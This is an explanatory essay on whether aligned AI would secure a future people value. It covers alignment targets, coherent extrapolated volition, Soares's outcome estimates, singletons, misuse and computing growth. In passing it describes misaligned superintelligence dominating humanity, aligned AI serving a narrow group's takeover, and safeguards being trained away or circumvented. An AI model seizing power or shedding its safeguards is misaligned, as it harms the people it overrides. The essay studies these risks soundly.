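# Whether successful AI alignment secures a future humans would value

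## What "aligned" and "a future humans would value" mean

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that people want them to pursue. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry behind it, which is older than the field, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Machines have become far more capable since then, and many researchers fear that a very powerful AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone or take lasting control of the world. The claim that successful alignment would bring a good future is separate from this fear, though the fear makes it natural to treat alignment as the whole problem. Even if engineers solve the technical problem completely, we can still ask whether humans would value the world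 that comes after.

Suppose an AI system does everything its users ask and never deceives them. It writes their reports, manages their companies, teaches their children and provides companionship. Companies that let it make their decisions outgrow those that don't, so in time nearly all companies do, and so do governments. Each request makes sense to the person making it. But a century later, people have little work that anyone needs and little say in how society is run. If the original users could compare that world with the alternatives, few would choose it.

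Milder cases already exist. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes recommendation systems that companies tune to keep people on a platform. The systems do what their operators intend, but some users end up scrolling compulsively, which erodes things they care about more. A person's wish for meaningful connection gets translated into daily active users, then advertising impressions, then quarterly revenue. Here the AI serves operators whose goals differ from the users'. That can't be the problem in the century-long example, where the users get exactly what they request.

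Großmann objects to the claim that an AI which helped to produce such a world was never aligned. If any bad outcome, however late, counts as proof of misalignment, then "aligned" no longer describes a property that anyone could test. Großmann gives the example of an imaginary AI that invents the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in the year 2000. It did well by the intentions and knowledge of the time, and severe harm decades later would not change what it had been aligned with. On this view, people should fix the target beforehand and judge the system against it.

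### Three targets

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano deliberately defined alignment narrowly. An AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes apples is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano treats working out what is right as a separate problem from getting an AI to try to do it.

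That still leaves open what H wants, and there are at least three things it could mean.

With *task alignment*, the AI does the tasks its users give it, in the way they want. Developers have strong reasons to aim for this, because companies pay for finished work and developers can easily collect human judgements of a poem or a piece of code. Nobody has a comparable data set for "create a just society". A task-aligned assistant may also refuse dangerous requests, such as helping to make a poison, but this is far from steering the world towards anyone's idea of the good.

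*Alignment with human values* also requires the AI to weigh what people care about, including things no one mentioned in the request. This requires an account of what values are, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for rarely attempting one. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) offers a workable account, in which values are the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. Preferences, by contrast, depend on how a person currently understands the options, and goals are often just strategies for serving a value. Someone may prefer one job to another, and have the goal of a promotion, because they value looking after their family.

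What "aligned" means also depends on whose values are meant. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes alignment with the person operating the system (direct alignment) from alignment with everyone its actions affect (social alignment). Because people disagree, it proposes only finding the partial ranking of outcomes that society can support and aligning AI with that for social alignment.

*Ideal-value alignment* aims at what people would want if they knew more and had reflected well. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would act on the wishes people would converge on if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. These ideal values can differ greatly from present ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), note that past societies practised slavery and the subjugation of women,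 and that the wrong was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. An AI aligned with the prevailing values of such a society would have helped to continue those practices.

Other authors draw finer distinctions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel begins with instructions, which an AI might follow too literally, and moves on to intentions, which can be clear but mistaken. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) expands this into a fuller list: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices suggest they want), informed preferences, interests and values. Instructions and intentions belong roughly with task alignment, and informed preferences are closer to the ideal. Revealed preferences are harder to place. A click is some evidence of what a person wants, but a preference can rest on false information,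 harm others, or be adaptive, meaning that people have trained themselves to want only what they expect to get.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects people's actual values as the target without asking for a full idealisation of them. It argues that evolution shaped human values for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, and that those values are a poor guide for large technological societies. It proposes that developers aim for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow pluralism only in trade-offs that respect those limits.

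The century-long example looks different under each of the three targets. If "aligned" means task-aligned, the story is consistent with alignment, because the AI completed every task and no one asked it to look after the long-run outcome. If it means aligned with human values, the AI should have noticed that people care about having a say in their own affairs, and should have warned them or declined some of the work. Whether that would have been enough depends on whose values it served and whether competitors also held back. If it means aligned with ideal values, the story is hard to construct, because an AI that pursued what people would want on reflection, and had the power to bring it about, would steer away from a world they would reject on reflection, unless it made a mistake. Arguments that alignment leads to utopia, such as the one made by the AI researcher Nate Soares, often assume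 a target of this last kind.

### Three readings of "value"

"A future humans would value" can also mean several things. It can mean a future that people alive now would endorse if they had an accurate picture of it, or one they would endorse after learning more and thinking carefully. It can also mean a future that is good whether or not anyone endorses it. Many people judge slavery this way, believing it was wrong even where nobody objected.

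All three leave out the approval of the people who will live in that future, because an AI could win their approval by changing what they want, without improving anything. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where the AI's own actions alter the preferences against which people will later judge it. For example, long contact with AI systems might make people more willing to let AI act on its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be content with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible. People can also be unhappy with good arrangements, so whether the population of 2126 is content doesn't settle whether its circumstances are good.

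A future can satisfy one of these readings and fail another. Someone alive today might be repelled by a future full of strange new kinds of minds, yet welcome it after long reflection. Soares expects the best futures to look alien in this way. Conversely, a future could please its inhabitants and still lack most of what matters. Forethought's essay describes a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss with no real autonomy or growth. That future might be superb if wellbeing consists only of good experiences, but if wellbeing also requires knowledge, friendship or achievement, almost everything of worth is missing. The essay does not say which theory is correct. Its argument requires only that a whole civilisation could settle on the wrong one and never notice.

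Some philosophers would deny that the last two readings differ. If an outcome can be good only because of what people care about, then "good whether or not anyone endorses it" can at most mean good by standards people would reach on reflection. Soares takes roughly this view, and holds that no set of values is built into the universe. Others think that moral truth does not depend on what anyone would conclude, in which case even ideal reflection might miss it.

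Much of the disagreement about aligned futures comes from people using different readings of "a future humans would value". Soares's argument for utopia relies on what people would endorse after reflection. The argument that growth in computing will leave biological humans (people with human bodies and brains, as opposed to digital minds) far behind is essentially a prediction about who will hold power. It is most directly bad news if the test is what people alive now would endorse, because most of them presumably want beings like themselves to keep a place in the world. Disputes over whether humans can keep influence and resources use the same test. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values can survive competition, "good" is closer to the reading that needs no one's endorsement. Carlsmith insists only that goodness and power are different concepts, and lists consciousness,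 pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak among the things at stake. Whether digital successors would count depends partly on what people would accept after reflection and partly on whether the successors would have experiences that matter in themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a pleasant future could still lose most of its potential value, which requires the reading on which a future isn't shown to be good by everyone approving of it.

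### Labour, the values behind it, and what they are for

People who talk about humans "losing out" to AI often conflate several kinds of loss. Carlsmith distinguishes them with the example of hiring a security guard to protect your children while they sleep. The guard provides the labour, and your care for your children is the value that directs it. The children are what you value, though they neither do the guarding nor give the orders.

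In ordinary life the three usually go together. Most people work at least partly for their own sake, so the same person supplies the labour, decides what it is for and enjoys the result. Advanced AI could separate them. Carlsmith thinks that, as technology approaches its limits, biological humans will not be competitive at almost any kind of work. That alone doesn't determine whose values will direct the machines that replace them. Each person might, for example, have an AI assistant that earns money, fights off threats and brings back resources for its owner to spend as they like. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and in some ways doubtful, but it is at least coherent for human values to direct the work after humans have stopped doing it.

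Technical alignment tries to connect values to labour by ensuring that an AI worker serves the purpose someone gave it. Even if this succeeds, the values themselves might put their holders at a disadvantage, for instance against agents with power-maximising values, which prize growth and resources for their own sake. Well-meaning people directing the AI can also harm what they value by misjudging what is good for it.

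In the century-long example, AI takes over the labour openly and with everyone's consent. The values directing it are still formally human, since every instruction comes from a person, but people express them through millions of separate requests, none of which is about the future as a whole.

### One ruler or many AIs

How much alignment settles also depends on how power is distributed among AI systems. One extreme is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, as could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton could contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own aims.

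The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls the expectation of such an outcome "AI monotheism" in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). In the usual story, one AI improves itself so quickly that it gains a decisive and lasting lead over every rival. Its aims then determine nearly everything, and even wealth and property exist only as long as the singleton allows them. If its makers aligned it with a reasonably selfless person, humanity's collective interest or coherent extrapolated volition, Millidge expects the future to have value "by our lights". If they failed, they get no second attempt. Alignment therefore seems to decide the whole matter in a singleton world. But the choice of target also matters a great deal, since a singleton perfectly aligned with a cruel ruler would give the ruler what he wanted.

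"AI polytheism" is Millidge's name for a world where many AI systems of roughly comparable power compete and cooperate, and none controls the rest. There might be a handful of very powerful AIs or, as Millidge puts it in the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), trillions of AIs. In such a world, aligning one system, or even most of them, does much less to determine the future than aligning a single dominant AI would. Some developers will fail to align their systems or not try. Systems that start out aligned may lose ground, because an AI that uses part of its resources to help humans expands more slowly than one that puts everything into expansion. The AIs also keep learning from each other, and even random drift in their aims would mostly move them away from what humans want.

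In other respects, the world with many AIs leaves more room for error. Developers can learn from a flawed system and improve the next one. A single rogue AI need not be fatal if defence is about as easy as attack and most other systems are sound, much as a society can survive having some criminals.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. Millidge leans weakly the other way. For one AI to break away, the time it needs to double its capability must be much shorter than its lead over the closest competitor, and training a successor model can take months. Weaker rivals can also band together, and their combined strength may exceed that of the leading AI. Under Bostrom's definition, though, a singleton could form without one AI defeating the others. Many independent agents would count as one if they came to share the same basic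 values or all enforced a single code of conduct, so the two forecasts are not quite opposites.

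## The argument that alignment is enough

Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every kind of thinking, believe that the future depends almost entirely on whether developers align it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this view as common, and rejects it. A slogan of Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, which *Positive visions for AI* quotes, comes close to it: "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". If we add alignment to the slogan, we get an argument that is hard to dismiss:

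1. Superintelligence will determine how the long-run future goes.
2. An aligned superintelligence tries to bring about what people would want on reflection.
3. It is far better than people at working out what that is, and at achieving it.
4. So it will solve whatever problems remain, or help people to solve them, in the way they would want.

If this argument is right, the future will be about as good as it could be, and nobody needs a separate plan for war, poverty or moral error.

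Soares made a strong version of this case in 2022. He expects humanity to build superintelligence sooner or later. Because software spreads easily, the only promising way he sees to stop others from building dangerous versions is to use one of the first such systems to restrict the rest. He also doubts that unaided humans could make good use of the resources within their reach. Human working memory holds fewer than ten items, while a superintelligence might attend to millions of complex thoughts at once. Deciding what the future should look like is also difficult, so Soares wants superintelligent help with that as well as with bringing it about.

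A common objection is that life without problems would be dull. *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* agrees and warns that an AI that aggressively solved everyone's problems could destroy the value of the future. But an AI that aimed at what people want on reflection would presumably leave them the problems they would rather solve themselves. Soares thinks it might just set up some guardrails and hand many of the choices back to humanity.

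### Soares's estimates

Soares sorts possible futures into seven grades. In a *strong utopia*, "at least 95% of the future's potential value is realized". A *weak utopia* is worse, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run glorious civilisations of merely human minds. A *pretty good* future is worse than a weak utopia, but at least as good as filling the same space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. Two mediocre grades are no worse than an empty universe, and differ in whether they contain much conscious experience. A *weak dystopia* is worse than an empty universe, and a *strong dystopia* is about as bad as physics allows.

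He then estimated how four scenarios would turn out:

| Scenario | Soares's estimate |
|---|---|
| Humans solve every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want | Almost 100% strong utopia |
| Humans never build superintelligence | 3% strong utopia, 15% weak utopia, 21% pretty good, 15% mediocre with much conscious experience, 42% mediocre with little or none, 3% weak dystopia |
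| A random alien species takes over, with a superintelligence aligned to its own values | Mostly pretty good or mediocre by human standards |
| Humans build a misaligned superintelligence | About 90% a universe largely without conscious experience, about 10% a future better than nothing |

Soares calls the numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. He rates the prospects of humans without superintelligence as poor mostly because he gives four-to-one odds that an alien species, or an AI that aliens built, would eventually overpower them. If neither aliens nor superintelligence ever appeared, his odds work out at about 14% for a strong utopia and 68% for a weak one, so he has a fairly high opinion of ordinary humans. He expects much worse from misaligned AI than from aliens because aliens, like us, would have evolved and so would be more likely to care about something we recognise.

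Soares is nearly certain about the first row and less confident about everything else in the table. Whether his near-certainty is justified depends on what the phrase "what they would ideally want" refers to.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Soares uses to compare human values with those of aliens, is the obvious candidate for the target. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

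Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would choose under better conditions, such as knowing more or having become the person they hope to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If he had become that person, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation also has to include how people would influence one another, since nobody's values develop in isolation.

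Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now, ranging from a wish they would readily agree with to one they would find incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not.

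The AI then looks for wishes on which many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

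Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with a better one. He wanted to keep the AI's programmers from imposing their own values on the future. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, uses the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they might have asked for glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to tell the AI to find out what they would want if they understood more.

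Even its advocates think the procedure is far too difficult for a first attempt. Arbital recommends that the first advanced AI do a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that its builders agree in advance to try coherent extrapolated volition with a later AI. Soares similarly distinguishes the "easy" alignment problem, getting an AI to restrict the spread of dangerous AI, from the "hard" one, aiming it at open-ended goals. The near-100% in his table would require solving the hard problem.

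### Would people's extrapolated wishes agree?

Calling extrapolated volition "coherent" assumes that human values converge, and LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that they don't among the proposal's main problems. Yudkowsky himself thought it quite unlikely that there is a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find.

He answers that the AI needs agreement only where it acts. It should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object to that, but it should not intervene over pizza toppings, on which people might never agree. Agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, not only on how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity can outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. According to Arbital, a minority who cared deeply about animals could therefore protect them without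 taking control of the AI, provided that few others had much to gain from harming the animals.

Arbital also suggests that people could accept the method before they know its results, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree that experiments should settle it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the physicists are measuring the same quantity. Two people might each reflect until their views are stable and still disagree widely, and Arbital concedes that people may not all have the same moral questions in mind to begin with.

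Optimists reply that space contains so many resources that a superintelligence could satisfy anyone's selfish wishes almost immediately, after which people could be generous while giving up very little. This would remove many conflicts. But a commenter on Arbital's page points out that people also care about what happens in the world as a whole, and that those wishes compete for resources however many there are. If one group wants the galaxies full of new minds and another wants them left untouched, having more galaxies wouldn't resolve their conflict.

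Arbital considers a case worse than a standoff, in which 90% of people, even after full reflection, would happily own artificial minds as slaves. It proposes letting the extrapolated wishes of those who contributed to the project accept or reject the overall result. If they reject it, the AI repeats the process without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors' wishes reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it also gives the people who build the AI a veto over the outcome for all of humanity.

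The way the AI resolves disagreements can also go badly wrong. Nick Bostrom proposed a "parliament" in which different positions bargain and, if bargaining fails, each has a chance of becoming dictator. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in it. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, which has a value of −100, while any other dictator would create a heaven with a value of 1. A random dictator then gives everyone else an expected value of 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, so they would be better off handing all their resources to the 1% in return for a promise of no hell. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should start the bargaining from a random dictator, and added that anyone who can't reliably spot such problems, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

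People may also disagree about whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's proposal includes all living humans, which Arbital defends as a simple line that people could agree on. But according to the comment on its page, a rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, a traditionalist might include the dead, and someone with many children might include future generations. Giving everyone equal weight would also sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

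Human wishes might still cohere in part, since most people would probably agree, on reflection, about avoiding extinction, torture and permanent tyranny. But an AI that acts only on such points of agreement would leave most of the future for people to shape themselves. This design is cautious and its outcome might be good, but it gives no reason to expect 95% of the potential value.

### How much the definition does

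In Soares's first scenario, humans have solved *all* the problems involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. If nothing then stops the AI from succeeding, a good outcome follows almost by definition.

The argument is still somewhat useful for working out how much "alignment" must include before it is enough. The AI must start from the right people's wishes and extrapolate them soundly, and no rival can be able to undo its work. An AI can be aligned in Christiano's narrower sense without any of these conditions being met. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who also prefers a narrow definition, argued in 2023 that perfect alignment techniques would still leave problems such as misuse, inequality and how to combine different people's preferences. Stephen Casper, another AI researcher, argued in 2022 that besides succeeding at alignment, whoever controls transformative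 AI must be benevolent and stable and must keep others from building it.

Developers can point to real progress in making AI follow its users' intentions. If they then conclude that the future will be good because aligned AI pursues humanity's ideal values, their evidence is about a different kind of alignment from their conclusion.

Superintelligence may determine the future in the sense that advanced AI systems together decide how things go, even if no single system does. But then the result also depends on how those systems compete and who owns them. *Positive visions for AI* predicts that incentives and resources will keep mattering, and draws a comparison with industrialisation. The industrial world is much richer than what came before, but studying its economics and politics would have been a better way to predict its effects than assuming that everything would improve.

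### What task-aligned AI leaves undone

The AI systems companies sell are mostly task-aligned, and the commercial reasons for this will remain as the systems become more capable. In 2015, Christiano distinguished *ambitious value learning*, which tries to teach an AI what people want over the very long run, even in situations nobody has faced before, from *narrow value learning*, which teaches it the more immediate goals people pursue day to day. Practical work has concentrated on the narrow kind, which is much easier and may be much safer.

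A task-aligned superintelligence could do an enormous amount of good, but whether it would solve a particular problem depends on whether anyone powerful asks it to, and on whether the same abilities make the problem worse. For example, AI that speeds up biology helps both the people developing vaccines and the people designing pathogens, so its effect on engineered pandemics depends on whether attack or defence is easier. The main obstacle to ending wild animal suffering is that hardly anyone would pay for a solution, and settlers could carry the problem to other planets. Digital minds, if they can suffer, might be even worse off, because companies could profit from creating them in huge numbers.

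A careful developer also cannot control what others do. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with the skill can train its safeguards away. In 2022 a developer trained GPT-J, an openly available language model, on posts from the forum 4chan. The resulting model tended to produce hate speech, and aligning GPT-J beforehand would have made no difference.

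Defenders of the argument can answer that the owner of an obedient superintelligence could help people with almost no sacrifice, just by telling it to make the world better for them. But deciding what "better" means would require settling most of the questions that the ideal-value target was meant to answer. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. An owner could ask it to work out humanity's ideal values and act on them. That would require an owner who wanted to do so, and it would bring back the original argument, along with all the difficulties of coherent extrapolated volition.

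### An AI that serves the few

Who controls an AI matters more the more faithfully it does what they want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes an apparent dilemma in which an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity might do so if it is misaligned, and would let the people who control it dominate humanity if it is aligned.

They treat alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group A. Such an AI gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside A, so there is no limit to how badly it may frustrate those aims. If A is the board of a company, everyone else is at risk, and even board members could use the AI against each other. The philosopher Simon Friederich had earlier concluded that alignment by its nature makes catastrophic misuse possible.

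Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this goes too far. If A contains every being whose interests matter morally, no one with a moral claim is left out. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might share human goals closely enough that it wouldn't seize power, yet not follow its controllers reliably enough to carry out a long plan of conquest. A would-be dictator also needs an AI whose goals change along with the dictator's own, because an AI that shares only the dictator's current goals would eventually stop cooperating.

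So alignment could in principle prevent a takeover without making misuse easier, but many current techniques can serve almost any goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, another model gives the feedback, following a list of written principles. Both methods work for whoever chooses the preferences or the principles. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the paper that introduced the second method, acknowledges that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. Users also keep finding ways around the refusals that developers train into their models, and a small amount of further training can remove those refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that progress on alignment plausibly raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, and that good governance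 is essential to contain it.

The usual reply is that few people want everyone else dead or miserable. If a superintelligence obeyed almost any psychologically normal person, the result might be tolerable for humans. Someone who owned a galaxy could end poverty without any real sacrifice, so even a slight wish to help others could be enough to make them do it. This argument seems right but incomplete.

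But nobody will pick the controller at random. People who seek and gain that kind of power may be less kind than average, and holding it may change them. There is less reason to be hopeful for animals than for humans, given how most people treat animals now. The reply also supports a far weaker claim than Soares's conclusion. A world can be comfortable for its inhabitants and still fall far short of a strong utopia, especially if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, the best futures are a narrow target.

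### Großmann's three claims

Even an AI that served everyone would need a definite target. Großmann argued in November 2026 that alignment is poorly defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general even for a definite target, and that such a guarantee would not be enough.

Values are hard to define even for small technical tasks. When researchers tried to remove gender bias from a language system, they removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to judge which was a harmful stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning. To align AI with human values in general, developers must decide whose values count and infer those values from incomplete evidence. The values also change over time, partly because AI itself changes them, an effect called "performative target shift".

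This is a serious problem for a system that keeps learning from people's current preferences. It is less serious for coherent extrapolated volition, which asks what existing people would want under better conditions and was designed with such influence in mind. Arbital warns against predicting what people will think in a thousand years, because the AI would affect the answer and because people might by then have accidentally altered their brains into permanent bliss. Still, the extrapolation has to start from some actual population. If that population has already spent decades with AI companions and advisers, the extrapolation will start from preferences that AI has already influenced to some extent.

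Another response, from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that people who disagree about values can still accept the result. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That problem may be easier, since people who disagree deeply about religion often accept the same courts and elections. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* takes a similar approach to society as a whole. It recommends keeping many futures possible and arranging public deliberation so that better arguments tend to win, and warns against aiming for one narrow ideal. Such a society could correct an AI's mistaken idea of the good if the society kept enough power to do so.

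Großmann's claim about guarantees rests partly on mathematical results. For some kinds of neural network, deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, so no method can always answer it correctly. These are worst-case results, and engineers might still verify a particular system designed to be verifiable. The argument from alignment to utopia assumes that alignment succeeds, so these results don't affect its logic. But they make it harder to know that the assumption holds before handing over control, and even a tiny failure rate adds up when people use a system millions of times.

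Großmann's claim about sufficiency bears more directly on the argument. He says that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not behave like an aligned system. In a study he cites by De Marzo and colleagues, each AI agent counted as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, but pressure to conform could push whole populations to the opposite opinion. Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. These organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann admits that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They do show that good behaviour in a single model is weak evidence of how many models will behave when they work together.

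Harm can also come from the way AI changes its surroundings. If police go where a model predicts crime, they record more crime there, so the model predicts more and even more police go. A public agency that takes comments from citizens may depend on each comment taking an afternoon to write, and could collapse once AI writes thousands in a minute. An aligned assistant might still be right to fulfill each request for a comment.

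A singleton that pursued ideal values could anticipate such effects and prevent many of them, so Großmann's examples are only a weak objection to Soares's first scenario. But they count heavily against the hope that companies will reach a similar outcome by aligning one product after another.

### Advisers who see trouble coming

An AI might foresee these dangers even if people can't. In the century-long example, in which people hand over their work and decisions one request at a time, somebody could ask in the tenth year where this was leading. An honest superintelligent adviser would tell them, and could suggest what to do about it. Alignment might then be enough indirectly, by giving people the means to solve the problems it doesn't solve itself.

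Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers as one way to preserve democratic checks once people's labour gives them less bargaining power. Wide access matters because a government with excellent private advice might use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The paper also proposes that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups.

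This is probably the best reply available to someone who expects task-aligned AI, because it requires only honesty and good forecasting. Its weak point is that people may reject the advice. A ruler in medieval Europe whose adviser explained that there is nothing wrong with homosexuality might have come to agree after long reflection, but would more likely have concluded that the adviser was broken or wicked. Such suspicion would not be foolish, since an AI persuasive enough to change someone's deepest convictions for good reasons could probably also change them for bad ones.

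Advice may be hard to act on even when everyone believes it. Suppose every company's adviser warns that handing all decisions to AI will eventually leave humans without influence, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment. A company that keeps humans in charge becomes slower than its competitors and may fail before the danger arrives. Its adviser can help it negotiate a binding agreement with the others, and superintelligent negotiators might be very good at that. But the rivals have to want an agreement, and the companies that are winning have the least reason to sign one.

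## The argument that computing growth leaves biological humans behind either way

The companies in that example fall behind because the people running them are slow. A more general argument starts from the same weakness and concludes that biological humans will lose their place in running the world whatever anyone signs, even if alignment succeeds:

1. Machine computing power keeps growing, and once an AI can do a piece of mental work, its owner can run more copies for the price of the chips and electricity.
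2. Human brains stay much as they are. Each runs on about 20 watts, its cells can't signal any faster, and a new one takes some twenty years to raise and educate.
3. So the biological share of all the thinking in the world falls towards zero.
4. Whoever does the thinking steers the world.
5. So biological humans drop out, whether or not AI is aligned.

The AIs' goals don't appear in the first four steps, so the conclusion seems to hold for both aligned and misaligned AI.

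Millidge gave one version of this argument, the *displacement version*, in the essay *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023). In it, machines outcompete humans at mental work. The "decoupling" is between thinking and human brains, which have so far always gone together. Engines have already displaced muscles in a similar way, and muscles now supply very little of the power that moves goods.

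The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws a much happier conclusion from similar arithmetic. In the *release version*, people merge with the machines and escape the limits of biology. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level by 2029. He expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s and connect its top layer to digital neurons in the cloud, expanding human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He calls this the Singularity, a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), he goes further and predicts "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine".

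The dates deserve some caution. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil predicting a billionfold increase by 2045, a thousand times more than the figure above. In 2010, Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86% accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower. The argument doesn't depend on his dates, though, only on machines passing brains at some point and then continuing to improve.

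### Comparing brains with chips

In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil compared the computing capacity of human brains and machines. He estimated that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second and treated that number as fixed. Machines then performed millions of times fewer, but their capacity was growing ever faster, and he expected them to overtake brains in the 2020s.

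The human total is nearly fixed compared with AI computing. There are about 8.3 billion people, and the United Nations projection that the philosopher David Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100, an increase of about a third. At its 2025 growth rate, AI computing increases by a third in about three months.

The amount of computing needed to match each brain is much less certain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing in FLOP/s, or simple arithmetic operations per second. One method estimates what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. Another takes a part whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible,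 thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues for a lower figure, with a "very conservative upper bound" of 10¹⁴, which is roughly what a single high-end gaming card can do. A reader objected that such chips run neural circuits very differently from a brain.

The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* converts 4 million of these into 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ each. One H100 therefore has about as much computing power as a human brain, using Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. The chip draws 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20.

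According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5 times a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Raw computing power may understate the change, because chips are also getting better at running AI agents. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

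The table below combines these figures. "Parity" means that AI chips have as much computing power as all living human brains. The third row uses Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ per brain.

| Computing power of one brain | AI chips at the end of 2025, in brains | Biological share then | Parity, if the stock of chips triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 2 billion | 81% | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 20 million | 99.8% | 2031 |
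| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 2 million | 99.98% | 2033 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 200,000 | 99.998% | 2035 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 20 | Almost 100% | 2044 |

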